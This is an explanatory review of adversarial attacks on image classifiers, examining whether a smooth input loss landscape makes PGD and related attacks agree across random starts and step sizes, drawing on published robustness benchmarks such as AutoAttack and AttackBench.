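# Smooth adversarial loss landscapes and the agreement between attacks on image classifiers

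## What does an attack optimise, and what does a smooth loss mean?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, usually too faint for a person to notice, that makes an image classifier label it wrongly. Algorithms called attacks find these perturbations by following the classifier's gradients. To measure robustness, researchers run an attack on every test image and report the robust accuracy, which is the share of images the classifier still labels correctly. This figure is an upper bound, because a better attack might cause more errors. It therefore matters whether repeated runs of an attack, with different starting points and settings, end up in the same place, and they often seem to. One explanation is that the loss, the quantity an attack is designed to raise, is a smooth function of the pixels, so every run climbs towards much the same maximum. Both "smooth" and "the same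 place" can mean several things, and the explanation is more plausible under some readings than others.

### The attack problem

To a computer, an image x is a list of d numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels each, so d = 3,072. The classifier turns this list into one score per class, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability p that the classifier gives to the correct label y:

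L(x, y) = −log p

A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the network's weights to push this number down. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to push it up. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the task as a constrained maximisation over the perturbation δ:

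maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attacker wants a wrong label and uses the loss as a stand-in for it. With ten classes, the label is always right when p, the probability of the correct class, is above one half (a loss below 0.69), and always wrong when p is below one tenth (a loss above 2.30). Between those values, the label depends on how the other nine classes share the remaining probability. Two runs can therefore end with the same wrong label at very different losses, or with different labels at nearly equal losses.

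The budget ε limits the size of δ, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single entry. With pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows every colour channel of every pixel to change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps at once, so the allowed set is a box around the clean image. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, √(Σδᵢ²), and its allowed set is a ball, within which an attack may concentrate the whole change on a handful of pixels. The two budgets are on different scales. For example, a corner of the 8/255 box around a CIFAR-10 image is at a Euclidean distance of ε√d, or about 1.74, from the image.

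### From one step to many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which solves the problem in one step by pretending that the loss is linear. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the clean image. Then

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + gᵀδ

Each entry contributes gᵢδᵢ to the rise. Inside an ℓ∞ box the entries do not compete for budget, so the best choice is to move every one of them by the full ε in the direction that its gradient favours:

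δ = ε · sign(g)

The predicted rise is ε times the sum of the absolute values of g. That sum can grow with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays tiny, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues explain why invisible changes cause so many errors. For logistic regression, the sign step is exactly optimal. Their logistic model told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised it to 99%. Under an ℓ2 budget, a larger change to one pixel leaves less for the others, and the same linear argument gives δ = εg/‖g‖₂.

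A deep network's loss is not linear, so the gradient at the clean image may mislead. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π returns the image to the allowed set. The "descent" in the name refers to descent on the negative of the loss. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) describes the two common versions. For ℓ∞, the projection clips each entry to within ε of its clean value. For ℓ2, the step follows the gradient divided by its length, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer.

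If a colour channel has a clean value of 100 on the 0–255 scale and the budget is 8, the attack may use values from 92 to 108. With a step size of 2, a starting value of 97 and a gradient that stays positive, the value climbs through 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The next step reaches 109, which the projection clips to 108. The value stays there unless the gradient changes sign. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so the channel moves by 2 whether the slope is steep or shallow. PGD with a fixed step size therefore does not slow down as it nears a maximum. It ends up at the edge of the allowed range or steps back and forth across the maximum.

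PGD usually begins from a random point in the allowed set. A restart is a further run from a new random point, and the evaluator keeps the best result. According to *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020), the random starting point helps only over several restarts, because it sends runs in different directions. If every run gave the same result, restarts would waste computation.

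Attack settings differ a good deal between experiments. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses 100 steps of ε/10, enough to cross the box five times. In one set of CIFAR-10 experiments, Stevinson and colleagues ran 100 steps of a fixed 0.01 against ℓ∞ budgets from 0.001 to 0.5. At the smallest budget, the step is ten times the budget, so each step moves a pixel to one edge of the box or the other. At the largest, the step is a fiftieth of the budget. Comparing robust accuracy across this range assumes that step size has little effect on the result.

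### Two landscapes with similar names

The loss depends on both the image and the network's weights θ. The input loss landscape is the loss as a function of the pixels, with the weights fixed. An attack changes the pixels to increase this loss. The weight loss landscape is the loss as a function of the weights, with the images fixed, and training changes the weights to reduce it.

Much of the research on "adversarial loss landscapes" studies how the loss changes with the model's weights, not with the input. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) uses the phrase for the worst loss within the perturbation budget as a function of the weights θ. The landscape plots in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) also show the loss as the weights vary. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*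 (2022) examines the landscapes over both the weights and the input and gives them separate names, which is safer.

A toy example from Liu and colleagues shows that the worst-case loss can have a kink in the weights even when the underlying loss is smooth in the input. Their loss is log(1 + exp(θx)), with a single weight θ and a clean input x = 1. An attacker who can change x by up to 0.6 picks x = 1.6 when θ is positive and x = 0.4 when θ is negative, so the slope of the worst-case loss with respect to θ jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at θ = 0. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamada and colleagues, 2021) implies that flattening the loss with respect to the input tends to make its gradient with respect to the weights change faster. A result about the weight landscape therefore can't simply be carried over to the input landscape, or the reverse, and the explanation of why attacks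 agree is about the input landscape.

### Four properties that go by one name

Even for the input landscape, "smooth" has at least four meanings.

The standard meaning in optimisation is that the gradient changes slowly. Kanai and colleagues give the definition for weights, and for pixels it reads

‖∇ₓL(x₁) − ∇ₓL(x₂)‖₂ ≤ β‖x₁ − x₂‖₂

for all pairs of images in the region of interest. The smoothness constant β bounds how fast the gradient can change per unit of distance. Where the loss has second derivatives, β also bounds its curvature in every direction, so *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) measures smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, the matrix of those second derivatives. Liu and colleagues ask for less when they use the word: they call a function smooth if its gradient is continuous, however fast it changes. Many networks fail even that test. They use ReLU units,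 which output max(0, u) and whose slope jumps at zero, so strictly speaking no finite β need exist. Researchers can still measure how much the gradient turns over a finite distance. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) does this by comparing the directions of successive gradients along a PGD run.

FGSM relies on the loss being nearly linear over the budget, meaning that for every allowed δ, the error of the linear approximation is small compared with the largest change in the loss. *Batch-in-Batch* (2024) tests this by comparing one-step and multi-step attacks, which should succeed about equally often if the loss is linear enough. Real networks can fail this test. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found markedly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random directions, which is a problem for the linear account because the attack moves along the FGSM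 direction. *SORA* (2026) plots a more extreme case, the loss of networks that have undergone catastrophic overfitting, a breakdown in training against one-step attacks. Along the FGSM direction, their loss has a bump close to the clean image and then flattens out, so the slope at the clean image poorly predicts the loss at the end of the step.

A loss is flat if it barely changes anywhere within the budget, which is close to saying that the model is robust. *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020) describes its loss surfaces as much smoother than those of rival methods, based on two-dimensional plots, and reports that the maximum loss fell from roughly 7.61 to 3.66. The lower maximum is good evidence of flatness, but it reveals little about how the gradient behaves. Such plots also show only two of the thousands of directions in the space. *Attacking Adversarial Defences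 by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) uses them to spot defences whose rough loss obstructs gradient-based attacks (a form of gradient obfuscation). One axis follows the sign of the gradient, and the other follows an arbitrary perpendicular vector.

The last property is the absence of poor local maxima. A local maximum is a point from which no small allowed move raises the loss. If every local maximum has a loss close to the highest in the allowed set, it matters little which one a run reaches.

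These properties come apart even for an "image" with a single pixel. Let the budget be 1, so that δ runs from −1 to 1:

| Loss as a function of δ | Gradient changes slowly | Near-linear | Flat | No poor local maxima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ² + δ/2 | yes (β = 2) | no | no | no |
| 10δ + 0.02 cos(1000δ) | no (β = 20,000) | yes | no | no |
| 0.001 sin(1000δ) | no (β = 1,000) | no | yes | yes, trivially |
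| 10 sin²(10πδ) | no (β ≈ 20,000) | no | no | yes |

Attack runs on the loss δ² + δ/2 can end at different points even though the loss is smooth. With small steps, a run that starts to the left of −1/4 climbs to δ = −1, where the loss is 0.5, while every other run climbs to δ = 1, where the loss is 1.5. If the starts are drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], on average three in eight runs end at the lower loss.

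The loss 10δ + 0.02 cos(1000δ) is a steep slope with a fine ripple. The ripple reverses the gradient hundreds of times, so an attack with very small steps stalls almost where it began, but one full FGSM step from δ = 0 lands within 0.01 of the highest loss available. Whether the attack succeeds therefore depends on its step size, even though the loss never differs from a straight line by more than 0.04.

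On 0.001 sin(1000δ), all runs reach nearly the same loss because the loss can hardly increase. The function 10 sin²(10πδ) has twenty separate peaks, all of height 10, so every run that reaches a peak ends at the same loss, even though the perturbations they find are scattered across the whole interval.

### Comparing directions

With thousands of pixels, researchers usually compare two perturbations by their cosine similarity:

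cos(δ₁, δ₂) = δ₁ᵀδ₂ / (‖δ₁‖₂‖δ₂‖₂)

The cosine between two perturbations is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In high dimension, the value expected by chance is close to 0. If we rotate the axes so that one vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector, scaled to length 1. The squares of that vector's d coordinates sum to 1, and for a random direction they all have the same average, so each averages 1/d and the typical cosine is about 1/√d in size. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls two random high-dimensional vectors "almost always almost orthogonal". *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) states more precisely that, with high probability, the angle in radians is within √(c log d / d) of a right angle, for a constant c.

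For CIFAR-10, 1/√d is 0.018, which corresponds to an angle about one degree from perpendicular. If two perturbations both sit at corners of the ℓ∞ box, a cosine of 0.2 means that they push 60% of the entries in the same direction and 40% in opposite directions. This agreement is weak in practice, but it is eleven times the typical chance value, so something systematic must be producing it. The cause can be slight. If two perturbations each have a cosine of 0.45 with the clean gradient and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is already about 0.2.

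High cosines also call for some caution, because two perturbations of equal length with a cosine of 0.9 are still 45% of that length apart. A synthetic task built by Stevinson and colleagues shows what close agreement looks like. It uses a linear network, so the best perturbation can be found by algebra. PGD's perturbations had average cosines of 0.92 to 0.97 with that optimum, compared with 0.00 for random perturbations of the same length. Ordinary image classifiers have no such formula, so researchers can only compare runs with one another.

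### Three claims inside one explanation

The idea that a smooth loss makes attacks agree combines three claims, and evidence for one can easily look like evidence for the others.

Loss agreement is the claim that different runs on the same image reach similar final losses. It is the weakest of the three claims but the most useful for measuring robustness, because a robustness score depends on how much damage an attack does and hardly at all on which pixels it changes. Loss agreement would hold if the loss had no poor local maxima, even if the gradient changed quickly.

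Direction agreement is the claim that different runs return perturbations with high cosine similarity. If the perturbations also have similar lengths and their cosine similarity is very close to 1, the runs have found nearly the same point, so their losses will be similar unless the loss changes abruptly there. Similar losses do not imply similar directions, as the twenty equal peaks show. On real classifiers, Mądry and colleagues found tightly clustered final losses at maxima nearly 90° apart.

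The step-size claim is that changing α hardly alters the result. It should be stated separately for losses and for directions, and a fair test has to let every run travel far enough. Ten steps of ε/100 cover at most a tenth of the budget, so a poor result from such a run reflects the short distance and is little evidence about the landscape. Some authors also call the attack's step size its learning rate, which can cause confusion. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* reports that lowering the learning rate raises the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, but this is the rate used to train the classifier. Changing that rate produces a different network with a different input landscape, whereas changing α only alters the attack's path across the same landscape.

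## Do different starting points and step sizes lead to the same perturbation?

Starting an attack from a different random point usually changes the final loss a little and the final perturbation almost completely. Changing the step size hardly affects robust accuracy on most adversarially trained networks, but it changes it by ten points or more on some other defences. The best evidence on starting points is from 2017, and newer work mostly tests something slightly different.

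### One hundred thousand starts

Mądry and colleagues ran the original experiment on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. They attacked ordinary networks and adversarially trained ones, which learn from perturbed images that an attack generates during training. For each of a few test images, they drew 100,000 starting points uniformly from the ℓ∞ box and ran PGD from each one until the loss stopped rising.

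For both kinds of network, the final losses for any one image formed a narrow cluster without extreme outliers, although the losses were much lower after adversarial training. The researchers also plotted the loss at each step for 20 runs per image. The curves rose in much the same way and levelled off after a few steps, and they were closest together on CIFAR-10.

The perturbations did not agree in direction. When Mądry and colleagues compared the end points pair by pair, the angles were close to 90° and the Euclidean distances were close to those between two random points in the box. For two uniform random points, the expected squared difference per entry is 2ε²/3, so the distance over d entries is about ε√(2d/3), or 1.4 for CIFAR-10 with an 8/255 budget.

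This distance is shorter than the ε√(2d), or about 2.5, that would separate two perpendicular perturbations at corners of the box. If perpendicular perturbations are only 1.4 apart, each has a length of about 1.0, which is typical of a random starting point, while a corner has length 1.74. So many pixels probably finished well inside the box. Some may have been stepping back and forth across a maximum. Others may have had a gradient of exactly zero, in which case PGD leaves them where the random start put them. Any pixels left there push the angles towards 90° regardless of where the maxima are. The inference is rough, since Mądry and colleagues describe the match in words, but it is a reason to doubt that the angles reflect only the landscape.

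In the line test, the loss was convex along the line between two maxima, highest at the ends and lower by a constant factor in the middle. It would have stayed level if the runs had reached different parts of one flat plateau. A linear loss would not dip between two equally high points either, so the dip is a sign of curvature within the perturbation budget. Even in the middle, the loss stayed well above that of a random point in the box.

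Mądry and colleagues also found that some adversarial perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the clean image, and that the overall correlation with that gradient weakened as the perturbations grew. On a linear loss, every run with enough steps would follow that gradient to the same corner of the allowed region. The linear network of Stevinson and colleagues comes close to this. Two vectors that each have cosine c with a third vector have a cosine of at least 2c² − 1 with each other, so two PGD perturbations that each have a cosine of 0.92 with the optimum must have a cosine of at least 0.69 with each other. PGD can therefore return consistent directions on some loss landscapes, but it did not on the 2017 image classifiers.

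### What extra restarts still find

Because the losses clustered, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much better maxima than PGD, though they allowed that isolated higher ones might exist. In later experiments, additional runs did help.

*Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) tested different starting points on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from Mądry's laboratory. Its method chooses starting points that push the network's output scores in random directions, because random pixel noise may leave those scores almost unchanged. These starting points worked better than random pixel noise in every setting, and the attack kept improving with more restarts. A tuned version outperformed the best previous attack after 20 restarts on CIFAR-10 and after 1,000 on MNIST.

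Both results can be true, because robust accuracy depends on the best run and a histogram mostly shows the typical one. Suppose an image's final losses cluster just below the level at which the label changes, and one run in 500 succeeds. The histogram would look tight, but 20 restarts would have a 4% chance of changing the label, and 1,000 restarts would have an 86% chance. A few such images in a test set are enough to make restarts worthwhile.

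The pattern also appears in newer architectures. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) attacked vision transformers and CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text. With three random starts per image, attack success rose on all four datasets, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. The experiment recorded only success rates, so it provides evidence about whether different starts reach similar losses, but not about whether they perturb the image in the same direction.

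Besides random starts, changing the update rule can make runs differ. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) does this by mixing earlier search directions into each new step. Five 100-step runs from random starts had almost the same success rate as one 500-step run without a random start, so for that attack, random starts added almost nothing beyond the extra steps. The paper also remarks that PGD-based methods tend to move towards the same local optimum. This remark concerns successive steps of a search, so it is compatible with the 90° angles, because runs from different starts can each head steadily for a different maximum.

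### Are there newer measurements of direction?

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to report the cosine similarity between perturbations from different random restarts of multi-step PGD, on either ordinary or adversarially trained classifiers. This is surprising, because anyone who runs an attack with restarts already has the perturbations. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* reports a related measurement, the cosine similarity between gradients at successive steps of one run, but a run can have a very stable gradient and still end far from where another run ends.

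Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ran a single-step attack on the same image from two random starts. They tracked one minus the cosine of the angle between the two perturbations while a network trained. After catastrophic overfitting, this value rose to almost 1, so the perturbations were nearly perpendicular.

The random start explains little of this. Suppose the two runs have identical gradient signs and take a step of 1.25ε, a common choice for this attack. The step moves most entries of the perturbation to the edge of the box whatever their starting value, and the cosine is about 0.94. The cosine can be near 0 only if the gradients at the two starting points point in unrelated directions. Networks with such gradients have also lost nearly all their robustness to PGD. Attacks on them succeed almost every time, so two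 runs can have the same outcome on nearly every image even when their perturbations are unrelated.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) studies classifiers that first pass the image through a diffusion model, an image generator that adds random noise and then removes it. It compares the perturbations from ordinary attacks with those from an attack given the defence's noise in advance, and all the cosines were below about 0.2. Each draw of the noise amounts to a slightly different classifier, so the result is better evidence of how perturbations carry over between similar landscapes than of how restarts behave on one landscape.

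### Different algorithms on the same image

In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) asked whether different attack algorithms produce similar perturbations. They used 200 images from 20 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and three main attacks. The basic iterative method (BIM) raises the loss while keeping the perturbation inside an ℓ∞ box. DeepFool searches for the nearest point at which the label changes. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) balances keeping the perturbation small against making the classifier more confident in a wrong label.

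When all the attacks ran on one ResNet-50 network, the average cosine between different algorithms' perturbations ranged from 0.13 to 0.31. Menn and colleagues then ran every attack on 270 networks and averaged each algorithm's perturbations. The cosines between these averages were higher, from 0.40 to 0.58. Using ten noisy copies of each image per network raised them further, to between 0.43 and 0.64.

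All these figures cover only the pixels of the labelled object, so they may not apply to the whole image. The object fills 45% of the image on average in this set. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph with that coverage, chance alone typically gives a cosine of about 0.004. The single-network values are at least thirty times that. Correlations between neighbouring pixels in real perturbations raise the chance level somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a cosine of 0.13.

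A value of 0.3 is also better agreement than it looks, because algorithms with different norms and goals can't be expected to reach 1 even on a linear loss. If g is the gradient of that loss, the best ℓ∞ perturbation follows sign(g) and the best ℓ2 perturbation follows g. The cosine between these two directions is 0.80 if the entries of g follow a bell curve, and lower if a few pixels dominate.

None of this tests random starts. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak et al., 2022) describes PGD as BIM with a random start added. BIM begins at the clean image, so repeating it on the same network gives the same perturbation, apart from rounding. The cosine between two runs would be 1 even on a landscape with thousands of maxima. The single-network cosines show that three different searches, mostly starting from the same point, produce perturbations that share a modest part of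 their direction.

### How averaging raises a cosine

Averaging can produce a jump from about 0.2 to about 0.5 even when the algorithms share only a very faint component. The jump therefore doesn't establish that they agree on something important once the noise is gone, although they may.

Suppose two algorithms each return a perturbation of length 1 on each of m models. On the same model, their cosine is a. Between different models, every pair of perturbations has cosine b, whether one algorithm produced both or each produced one. Now add up each algorithm's m perturbations. The inner product of the two sums has m same-model terms and m(m − 1) cross-model terms, so it is ma + m(m − 1)b. The squared length of each sum is m + m(m − 1)b. Dividing the first by the second gives the cosine of the averages:

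cos = (a + (m − 1)b) / (1 + (m − 1)b)

Let a be the cosine between perturbations from two runs on the same model, and b the cosine between perturbations from different models. If we average each run's perturbations over m models, the cosine between the two averages is a when m = 1, and it stays at a for any number of models if b is zero. But with m = 270, a = 0.2 and b = 0.002, it is 0.48. A cross-model cosine of 0.002 can't be detected by comparing two models, because it is smaller than the typical chance value for one pair of perturbations. Across 270 models, the part the perturbations share adds up while the rest largely cancels.

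The formula fits the reported figures rather well. A rise from 0.13 to 0.40 requires b = 0.0017, and a rise from 0.31 to 0.58 requires b = 0.0024. So a common component of about the same tiny size could account for both ends of the range.

It is less certain that b is that small. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) compared the gradients of different ImageNet networks and found cosines close to 0 for every pair, which supports a small b. But *Tuning for Two Adversaries* found a median cosine of about 0.25 between the input gradients of two networks on CIFAR-10. Putting b = 0.25 into the formula gives an averaged cosine of about 0.99, far above anything Menn and colleagues saw.

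A large b is still possible if perturbations from different algorithms agree less across models than perturbations from the same algorithm. If c is the cosine between different algorithms on different models, and b is still the cosine for the same algorithm on different models, the averaged cosine is (a + (m − 1)c) / (1 + (m − 1)b), which approaches c/b as the number of models grows. With a = 0.2, b = 0.25 and c = 0.12, this limit is again 0.48. We can't tell from the averaged figure alone whether the models share almost nothing or share a good deal that the algorithms exploit differently. Reporting b and c next to the averages would show which is the case.

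Averaging also changes what the perturbation does. Menn and colleagues rescaled the perturbations so that every entry changed by exactly 0.02, then tested them on four networks outside the set of 270. The BIM perturbation computed on ResNet-50 reduced that network's accuracy to 0% but left VGG-16 at 67.5%. The averaged perturbation, made with noisy copies, left ResNet-50 at 13.0% and VGG-16 at 12.5%. Part of what an attack finds on one network is specific to that network, and averaging removes that part. Menn and colleagues attribute what remains to features of the photographed object, which would be a cause of agreement separate from smoothness. The unaveraged range of 0.13 to 0.31 is the relevant one for where runs on a single network end.

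### How many different perturbations work?

There is little reason to expect different runs to find the same direction if many directions fool the network. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations can fool a network on the same image. In their method, a perturbation must have a cosine of at least α with the gradient to raise the loss enough. The squared cosines between perpendicular vectors and the gradient sum to at most 1, so k such perturbations must satisfy kα² ≤ 1, which means k can't exceed 1/α². They show that this limit is attainable, up to rounding and the number of dimensions.

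Up to four perpendicular perturbations can succeed if success requires half of the gradient's full effect, and up to a hundred can if it requires only a tenth.

On MNIST, with an ℓ2 budget of 5, they found an average of 44.28 perpendicular adversarial perturbations per image for a fully connected network, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. For a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, the average was 15.18. A random perturbation of length 5 from the space that these directions span fooled the fully connected network 99% of the time and the convolutional one 80% of the time. However, the budget was about three times the average distance needed to change the label on a similar network, which was 1.64 in the adversarial direction. A smaller budget raises the required α and allows fewer solutions.

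*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) constructs k perpendicular corners of the ℓ∞ box, each with a cosine of 1/√k with the corner that FGSM picks. With k = 16 the cosine is 0.25, so each corner agrees with FGSM's on 62.5% of the entries. If the gradient is spread evenly over the pixels, the predicted rise in the loss at each corner is a quarter of FGSM's. An image on which FGSM could fool the classifier with a quarter of the budget would then have at least 16 perpendicular adversarial perturbations within the full budget, as long as the linear approximation holds.

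These counts show that an attack can succeed without finding the best direction, but they alone do not explain the 90° angles. The construction works even on a perfectly linear loss, where PGD would go to the same corner every time because that corner has the highest loss and the perpendicular alternatives are not maxima. In practice, Mądry and colleagues continued their runs until the loss stopped rising, and the runs still ended at separate points.

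Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, estimates that the number of distinct class regions around an image is 10 to the power of some hundreds. The estimate is based on single perturbations that change the labels of many images at once, each to a class chosen in advance. On a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes and an input size of 224 × 224, the attack succeeded on every image in batches of up to about 160. Fort reasons that if a perturbation sends each image to a random class among C, it hits all n chosen classes with probability C⁻ⁿ, so there must be about Cⁿ regions for such a perturbation to exist. With C = 1,000 and n = 100, that is 10³⁰⁰ regions.

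The counting step is doubtful. If there are two classes and n images whose gradients are all perpendicular, one perturbation can push each image to either class independently. All 2ⁿ combinations are then available, although the space around each image contains only two regions. Multi-attacks show very many combined outcomes across images, but they imply many regions around each image only under Fort's assumption that the classes are scattered at random.

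Fort has better evidence that regions of many classes lie near an image, from experiments that start from a single image. In one, two perturbations define a flat slice through the space of images, and Fort optimised them so that 288 points on the slice received chosen labels, which spell out letters and draw a tortoise. In another, adding P, 2P, 3P, 4P and 5P to the image, where P is a single perturbation, gave five different chosen classes. P and 5P have a cosine of 1, so perturbations that point in the same direction can still produce different wrong labels if their lengths differ. However, many of Fort's perturbations are well above 8/255, so the regions they reach may lie outside the usual budget.

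### Does the step size matter?

Croce and Hein (2020) made the most useful comparison of step sizes in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They thought the fixed step size was one of PGD's main weaknesses and designed a replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), that chooses its own step size.

APGD begins with a step size of 2ε, large enough to carry any entry from one side of the box to the other. It uses momentum, so each move keeps some of the previous one. At set checkpoints, which in a 100-step run are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, it may halve the step size. It does so if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if it did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it continues from the best point so far. The run therefore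 explores the box early on and later refines the best point it has found.

In a first test, Croce and Hein attacked adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, including those of Mądry and colleagues. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. At every step size, the loss tended to level off below the loss that APGD reached, and running PGD for longer did not close the gap. A plateau is therefore poor evidence that an attack has found the highest loss it could, and the tightly clustered final losses from 2017 were probably below the maximum.

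The larger comparison covers 49 networks from published defences, 43 of them built to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Croce and Hein's full evaluation, which adds defences with random components, has more than 50. Each attack had 100 steps and five restarts, so even runs with the smallest step, ε/10, could move far enough from their starting points. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for seven CIFAR-10 networks under plain PGD and APGD, both using the cross-entropy loss, and under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as broken if any of them breaks it.

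| Defence | PGD, step ε/10 | PGD, step ε/4 | PGD, step 2ε | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 44.9 | 44.8 | 46.5 | 44.6 | 44.0 |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 55.3 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 55.1 | 53.1 |
| "Free" adversarial training, a cheaper variant | 44.5 | 45.6 | 48.8 | 43.3 | 41.5 |
| Feature scattering | 67.4 | 66.8 | 57.3 | 62.0 | 36.6 |
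| Restricted hidden space | 17.0 | 13.8 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| Neural level sets | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 40.2 |
| Modified softmax loss | 85.7 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 85.6 | 0.0 |

Step size has little effect on measured robust accuracy for most adversarially trained networks. Among the twelve CIFAR-10 networks most robust under AutoAttack at 8/255, changing the step from ε/10 to ε/4 moved robust accuracy by at most 0.17 percentage points. Even the very crude search with a step of 2ε was only 0.2 to 1.6 points worse than the one with ε/4. "Free" adversarial training is an exception, with a spread of more than four points.

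On feature scattering and the restricted hidden space, a step size of 2ε was by far the best, beating ε/10 by 10.1 and 12.7 points. Croce and Hein suspect that such defences change the loss so that following the gradient in small steps fails, and that 2ε works because it is in effect a random search partly guided by the gradient. An evaluator who tried only ε/10 and ε/4 on feature scattering would have seen two similar results, both about 30 points too high.

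The neural level sets network had an accuracy of 78.94% under attack at every step size, with and without momentum, and with APGD, but this figure is almost 39 points too high. The network is so confident in its labels that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic, so the attacks barely move at any step size. With the modified softmax loss, plain PGD on the cross-entropy gave 85.7% at all three step sizes, while plain PGD on the gap between the highest wrong score and the correct score gave less than 2%.

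The choice of objective matters on the well-behaved networks too. For the same twelve networks, replacing the cross-entropy in APGD with a loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn lowered robust accuracy by 0.5 to 13.6 points. Switching between two sensible step sizes has a tiny effect by comparison. Runs that agree across step sizes may therefore have reached only the best result possible with one objective, and a different objective could find clearly better perturbations.

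With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of the 43 ℓ∞ networks. The average gain was modest, with 54.00% robust accuracy under APGD and 54.84% under the best single fixed-step version. APGD's practical advantage is mostly that nobody has to guess the step size, which is useful because the best fixed step size differed from one network to the next.

Mądry and colleagues based their conjecture about PGD partly on MNIST. Plain PGD at its best step size left their MNIST network with 90.8% robust accuracy, and APGD left it with 89.4%. Square Attack, which tries random square patches and uses no gradients, left it with 88.6%. PGD therefore missed perturbations that could be found without special knowledge of the loss landscape.

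### What newer benchmarks add

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and a smaller selection on ImageNet, with at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. It scores an attack by how close it comes, across all perturbation budgets, to the best result any of the attacks found for each image. A score of 100% means that no other attack in the benchmark did better on any image at any budget.

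None of the attacks that came first in their category used a fixed step size, which fits Croce and Hein's argument, but the margin in the ℓ∞ category was small. On CIFAR-10, a version of APGD that targets particular wrong classes scored 97.6%, compared with 94.6% for BIM, which uses a fixed step size. On ImageNet the scores were 99.2% and 98%, and BIM was slightly ahead of ordinary APGD. Cinà and colleagues ran every implementation with its default settings, so the benchmark can't isolate the effect of the step size.

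Other settings made far more difference. Under an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, the original APGD code scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and the version in a popular software library scored 26%. The library used five random starts by default, while the original used one. Because the number of passes was fixed, the extra restarts used up computation that the attack needed to find smaller perturbations. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, two implementations of APGD scored 97% and 39.1%, and Cinà and colleagues noticed that they used different loss functions by default. Two research groups could therefore both report running "APGD" on the same loss landscape and get very different results.

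Sheatsley and colleagues split well-known attacks into components, such as the optimiser, the loss and the random start, and recombined them into 576 attacks. Across seven datasets, how much a component helped depended on the data, the budget, the other components and whether the network had been adversarially trained. An evaluator therefore has little basis for assuming that a step size or number of restarts that worked on one network will work on another.

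These step-size comparisons all measure accuracy, loss or perturbation size. None measures the cosine similarity between the perturbations that the same attack finds with different step sizes, so the claim that step size doesn't change the perturbation's direction is untested, even on networks whose robust accuracy barely changes with step size.

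## When would smoothness force attacks to agree?

Smoothness forces every attack run to end at the same perturbation if the gradient stays close enough to its value at the clean image throughout the region the attack can search. Under an ℓ2 budget, there is an exact threshold for how much the gradient can change. Below that threshold, runs end at the same perturbation from any starting point and with any sensible step size. Under an ℓ∞ budget, which most attack experiments use, no such threshold exists, and smoothness does far more to make runs reach similar losses than to make their perturbations point in similar directions.

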